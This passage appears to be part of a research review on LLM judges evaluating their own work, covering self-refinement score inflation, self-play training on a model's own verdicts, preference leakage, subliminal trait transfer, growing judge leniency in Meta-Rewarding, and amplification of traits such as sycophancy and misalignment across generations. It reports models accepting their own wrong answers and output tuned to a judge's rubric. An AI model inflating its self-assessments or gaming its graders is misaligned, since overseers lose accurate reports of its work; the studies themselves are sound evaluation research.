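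Xu and colleagues' own data show the effect of selection without revision. They had three open models write up to 32 translations of each sentence and each pick the one it scored highest. LLaMA2-7B overrated a single translation by 8.75 points on average, but its pick from 32 by 20.9. For Mixtral the bias rose from 12.4 to 18.5, and for DeepSeek from 14.8 to 18.5. With a single translation there was nothing to select from, so these models already overrated their work. It is unclear how much the loop made their judgment worse. Scoring the final translations again would help, because a score that was high by luck should fall, while a translation with an error that the model consistently misses would keep its high score.

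Hu and Tang found the same inflation in loops with no LLM judge. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks with known answers, and the system kept a rewrite if it got more test items right. With 16 test items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on separate items. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

However, selection cannot explain the essay results, because Pan and colleagues passed every revision to the next round, including those with lower scores. Their judge was also noisy. In the choral speaking series, GPT-3.5 once returned its essay unchanged, and the score for detail dropped from 9 to 7. But without a rule that keeps the highest scores, such noise should average out.

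### Newer models and harder tests

Both 2024 papers used models that are now old. A July 2026 study tested newer ones with an answer key that the judge never saw. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used self-play, in which one model writes the answers, judges them and trains on its own verdicts:

1. Qwen3-4B writes four answers to each of 128 grade-school math problems, with its usual reasoning switched off.
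2. The same model accepts or rejects each answer without seeing the solution.
3. DPO training makes accepted answers more likely than rejected ones.
4. The cycle runs a second time.

On 1,319 separate test problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the answer key instead of the judge during training, this inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by 3 percentage points. The judge's verdicts, not the training method, had therefore caused the inflation.

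Other models also accepted a larger share of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers after the training, so self-preference does not fully explain this result. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the wrong answers written before the training and 57% of those written afterward. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose from 76% to 92%.

The pattern also appeared without training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them itself. With one program per problem, the share the judge accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. When the judge chose one of the 16 programs for each problem, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that passed the tests barely changed.

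The gap in the math result could be so large only because accuracy was low. If a is the share of correct answers, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers it rejects, then the gap between acceptance and accuracy is (1 − a)f − am. It cannot exceed 1 − a, the share of wrong answers. With reasoning switched off, that limit was about 80 points and the measured gap was 74. With reasoning on, in a single run on a variant of the test, the model got 84% right and the gap was about 9 points. Inflation also does not always occur. Of five runs with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, three showed clear inflation and two showed none.

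Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the one it was grading. Qwen3-4B accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to solve the problem itself and reject if unsure, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to an answer first. A similar idea had already reduced GPT-4's math grading errors in 2023. Some of the benefit may come from a larger reasoning budget, because in the Gemma runs the judge that solved the problem first could use up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had 256. The judge also has to be able to solve the problem. On the coding task, committing first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8B judge but widened it from 59 to 64 points for the 1.7B judge.

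Zhou's models were small, and the evidence on larger ones is less direct. *RefineBench* (2025) found that self-refinement changed average scores by only −2.5 to +2.6 points, even for leading models of the time. When told explicitly what to fix, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 94.3% by the third round. Like GPT-4 with the Yoruba sentence, these models could often correct their work but had trouble identifying what was wrong with it.

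Rising scores are still hard to interpret when the writing model works toward the judge's criteria. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), the writing models saw the 26-item rubric that the judges would use, and no humans checked the grades. The paper acknowledges that higher scores may reflect writing to the rubric rather than better work.

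*Vibe Patenting* (2026) compared an LLM judge's scores with those of patent attorneys. One model revised patent drafts for nine inventions over four rounds. Its average score from the judge rose from 5.43 to 6.71 when it could read the judge's report, and to 6.33 when it couldn't. Patent attorneys graded 22 of the drafts, and the judge scored the quality of the figures 2.61 points higher than they did on average. The extra 0.38 points from reading the report may therefore be a real improvement or only a better fit to the judge.

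## Does a judge's bias grow when each model trains the next?

Unlike self-refinement, training changes the model itself, and the model trained in one round may be the judge in the next. A bias could then grow over several generations of models, each learning from the outputs or verdicts of the one before.

For that to happen, the judge's bias must reach the model it trains, and that model must judge with the same bias or a stronger one. Nothing outside the loop, such as an answer key or new human ratings, can be correcting it. A simple formula shows how the bias would add up:

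b(next) = g × b + s

If the current judge's bias is b, the next judge's bias is gb + s, where g is the share that carries over and s is the bias that each round adds. Suppose s is 2 points and the first judge has no bias. If g is 0.5, the bias rises to 2, 3 and 3.5 points and levels off at 4. If g is 1, it reaches 20 points after ten rounds, and if g is 1.2, it reaches about 52. These numbers are illustrative and are not fitted to real training.

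Even the sign of s is uncertain for self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that half of the self-preference results they rechecked lost statistical significance when they applied their control, and some judges favor other models' answers over their own.

### From the judge to the model it trains

Preference leakage is a judge's bias toward models trained on data from the judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against each other.

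The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers being compared. If each student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. With Mistral-7B students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with Qwen2.5-14B students.

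The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Judge's relation to the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had trained on the judge's outputs, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer had trained on the judge's outputs, new prompts | 22.3% |
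| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5) | 2.8% |

The rows with scores of 19.3% and 22.3% come closest to a training chain. In these rows, a student of GPT-4o wrote the training data for a new student, and GPT-4o still favored the new student when judging. The leakage after this second round of training was 80% to 95% as large as after the first, so it did not grow.

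Student models trained with DPO only on a judge's choices between pairs of answers showed much less leakage, with a score of 5.2%. Most of the leakage therefore comes from copying the judge's text. Rewriting the students' answers to remove their style roughly halved the score for the GPT and Gemini pair, from 17.5% to 9.0%.

The leakage score measures only how much two judges disagree, so it cannot show which one is wrong. GPT-4o and Llama may score near zero because they have similar preferences. A smaller test with human labels gives better evidence of bias. GPT-4 wrongly chose answers from models trained on its outputs 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected them. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples cut the difference to 7.3 points.

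*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a judge's scores can pass on a trait when the student never receives the judge's text. The models had 1 to 2 billion parameters. The student wrote lists of made-up words or of numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, prompted or fine-tuned to prefer one animal, such as elephants. It scored each list by the log-probability it gave to the text. Reinforcement learning then made the student more likely to write the higher-scoring lists in each group of eight. To isolate the trait, the researchers compared each student with one whose judge preferred a different animal.

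The student's preference moved toward the judge's animal in 18 of 46 valid setups. This transfer disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges. The animals' names never appeared in the lists, but the judges favored numbers of a certain size or made-up words that shared letters with their animal's name.

The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative odds of the two animal names by about 7%, but the students' answers rarely changed. Judges from another model family produced no detectable transfer in any setup, and neither did larger judges in the setups tested. A follow-up used judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, the trait had shifted in six of twelve setups, but in two of those six it moved away from the judge's preference.

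These results matter most for a model that trains on its own verdicts, because the judge and student then start from the same weights. But a log-probability distinguishes between lists much more finely than a written grade does. The ranking of the eight lists was enough to pass on the trait in both setups where Kim and Choi tested it, but a grade from 1 to 10 would leave many lists tied.

### When the trained model becomes the judge

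*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a loop that trains one model both to write answers and to judge them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers to each prompt and scored every answer 11 times on a five-point scale. Then, as a "meta-judge", it compared pairs of its own judgments of the same answer and chose the more accurate one. DPO trained the model on the better answers and, for the first two of four rounds, on the better judgments.

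The judge became more lenient. Its average score for a set of answers, all from the original model, rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 in two rounds, so better writing can't explain the rise. The likely cause is the meta-judge, which chose the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% after one round of training. The meta-judge's position bias also grew. This is the clearest case here of a judge's bias growing because the judge trained on its own verdicts.

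Leniency differs from self-preference, however, because a judge that adds half a point to every answer still ranks the answers in the same order, at least until many of them reach the maximum score. The judge's choices even improved by one measure. GPT-4 agreed with its picks of the best and worst of seven answers 64.5% of the time after four rounds, up from 55.8% for the original model. On a fixed set of 170 pairs, agreement hardly changed. The paper also reports that the judge improved little on text it had not written. That could leave it better at judging its own outputs than others', but the researchers did not test whether it favored its own.

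The same experiment shows how a rule from outside the loop can limit a bias. Judges that favor long answers make the writer's answers longer each round. To counter this, the researchers chose the shortest of the near-top answers as the winner and the longest of the near-bottom answers as the loser. Answers averaged 2,003 characters after the fourth round with this rule and 2,212 when they turned it off for that round.

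Errors can also grow when no judge writes a verdict. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which a model rewards itself, mostly by checking whether its answers agree. One version gives a reward of 1 to answers that match the majority and 0 to the rest. Suppose a model answers a math problem eight times and gives the same wrong number five times and the right one three times. All eight rewards are then wrong, and training makes the wrong majority larger.

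In tests on arithmetic, reward errors built up during training and drifted toward over-reward, meaning rewards for wrong answers. For the same total error, over-reward did more damage than under-reward. Rewards from an LLM judge depended less on the model's confidence overall, but could still depend strongly on it when the answer was wrong. To counter these errors, the researchers pooled answers from several models, which improved results by 6.2% over the best single-model method.

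*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It measures how unsure a model is with κ, the average of 1/p across prompts, where p is the probability the model gives to its own most likely answer. If p is 0.25 for every prompt, κ is 4, and if p is 0.9, κ is about 1.1. A single round of training on n examples can fail if κ is large compared with n, but the paper proves that the effect of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially over repeated rounds.

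But the reward in this proof is the model's own log-probability, and "failure" means giving the model's most likely answer a probability of one-half or less. A model that becomes confident in a wrong answer therefore counts as a success. The theorem shows that self-rewarding can make a model more confident, but it gives no reason to expect a judge's bias to fade. It is compatible with the growing errors that Tan and colleagues measured.

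### Seven traits over many generations

The most detailed study of amplification, the strengthening of a trait from one generation to the next, is by Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. "Idempotent" means that repeating a step changes nothing further. They gave models one of seven traits by training them on a small set of examples:

- "bliss", a mystical and emotional tone
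- "lucky", a superstitious optimism
- hopelessness
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user
- misanthropy
- misalignment, in the form of risky financial advice
- pessimism about the stock of the chipmaker NVIDIA

Each model then produced the training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 100 how strongly the answers to 12 test questions showed the trait. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth round or later, the rating was at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

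In supervised fine-tuning, every round started from the original model, so a trait could pass to the next round only through the generated text. Traits usually persisted or faded. With enough data, the bliss trait lasted 20 rounds without growing. The cases where a trait grew were sensitive to small changes in the setup. The lucky trait grew in two runs with 24 starting examples, but with 26 it had almost vanished by the sixth round.

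Amplification was also fragile when the researchers repeated the runs that had shown it, or close variants of them. When they kept the same first trained model but made new random choices afterward, 43 of 170 runs showed amplification. When they also retrained the first model, only one of 170 did. That last figure somewhat overstates the fragility, because some retrained models never acquired the trait and had nothing to amplify.

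The researchers also trained models on free-form documents, as a small-scale stand-in for learning from web text. Only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. The examples they highlight came from rounds with 30 documents, and the effect disappeared with 50. Amplification was probably rare because each new model copies the last one imperfectly and loses some of the trait.

DPO gave a different result. The main version, which used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, worked like this:

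1. Train the model to prefer 100 examples of the trait to its own ordinary answers.
2. Have the newest model answer 40 to 160 prompts, and mark all of its answers as winners.
3. Have the original model answer the same prompts, and mark all of its answers as losers.
4. Train the newest model on these pairs, keeping the weights from the previous round, and repeat from step 2.

Bliss and lucky grew strongly across a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. Growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model. It remained only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then it stopped after the second round.

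Growth required both weights that carried over and a preference that pushed in the same direction every time. When the researchers kept the weights during document training, using the same 4-billion-parameter model, no trait grew. In the formula, keeping the weights holds g near 1, and s stays positive as long as the winners show more of the trait than the losers.

Amplification often made the models worse. One "lucky" model ended up repeating emojis, and "hopeless" models repeated apologies. DPO did less damage, and coherence ratings mostly stayed high, but sentences became much shorter, which a developer who checked only the coherence ratings could miss.

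This experiment is weak evidence of how real judges behave, because no LLM judge chose the winners. GPT-4o-mini measured the traits, but its ratings weren't used in training. The rule that the newest model always wins was meant to represent users who come to prefer recent models. A judge with mild self-preference would push training toward the newest model's answers much less. If it chose the newest model's answer in 55 of 100 pairs of equal quality, the other 45 choices would offset 45 of those, leaving a net push of 10 pairs instead of 100. A competent judge might also reject a page of emojis, even if it came from the newest model.

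Self-preference also requires a competing answer from another model. In Meta-Rewarding, all seven answers to a prompt came from the same model, so the judge could not favor one because of who wrote it. It could still favor the wording most typical of itself, and the log-probability reward that Fu and colleagues analyzed is the purest form of that preference. The results from Roe and colleagues apply more directly to training that compares new outputs with those of older or different models.

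### Gender bias in generated biographies

A bias that is already in a model may behave differently from a trait that researchers add. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions. In each of five rounds, the model then wrote new biographies and trained on them, with no judge involved. In one setup it continued the opening of a real biography, and in the other it wrote a new one after seeing three examples.

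The researchers measured how often the model correctly identified the professions of men and of women. They squared the difference between the two rates for each profession, then averaged the results to get a gap score, where a higher score means more bias. They also tracked the model's score on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%. After training on the human biographies but before training on any generated ones, the model had a gap score of 13.18 and an MMLU score of 42.1%.

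| How the model wrote | Starting weights each round | Gap after round 1 | Gap after round 5 | MMLU after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued a real opening | Previous round's | 15.84 | 19.38 | 32.1% |
| Continued a real opening | Same each time | 17.51 | 17.92 | 39.1% |
| Saw three examples | Previous round's | 16.36 | 13.45 | 24.6% |
| Saw three examples | Same each time | 16.39 | 18.90 | 37.3% |

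Restarting did not prevent the bias from growing here, though it did in most of the DPO runs by Roe and colleagues. In the restarted runs that continued real openings, nearly all of the increase came in the first round, which looks more like leveling off than runaway growth. The scores were also noisy, with the gap in those runs falling to 14.15 in the third round and rising to 18.34 in the fourth.

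Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's general ability clearly declines. The first round supports this, since the gap rose in all four setups while MMLU scores fell by less than two points. Later rounds are harder to interpret. With weights carried over and three examples in the prompt, the gap returned almost to its starting level, but by then the model's MMLU score was no better than random guessing.

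The two studies differ in too many ways to say why restarting worked in one and not the other. Links between gender and profession were already in the Qwen model and in the human biographies, whereas the seven traits came from a few examples and had to be passed on in each round of copying. The biography study also used far more text per round than the trait study, and its model was much smaller than most of the trait study's models.

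### The missing experiment

A brief search of papers from mid-2025 onward found no experiment that measured a real judge's self-preference over several generations. The closest result comes from Meta-Rewarding, where the judge grew more lenient. Zhou's two-round self-play experiment also trained a model on its own verdicts, and the model accepted more wrong answers, but the experiment did not isolate self-preference.

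Researchers could test this directly by training a model on its own verdicts for several rounds, using questions with known answers. After each round, they could measure that generation's bias, b, with the control by Roytburg and colleagues, which replaces the judge's wrong answers with other models' wrong answers. Training a second series on an unrelated judge's verdicts would show how much of any growth came from the model judging itself.
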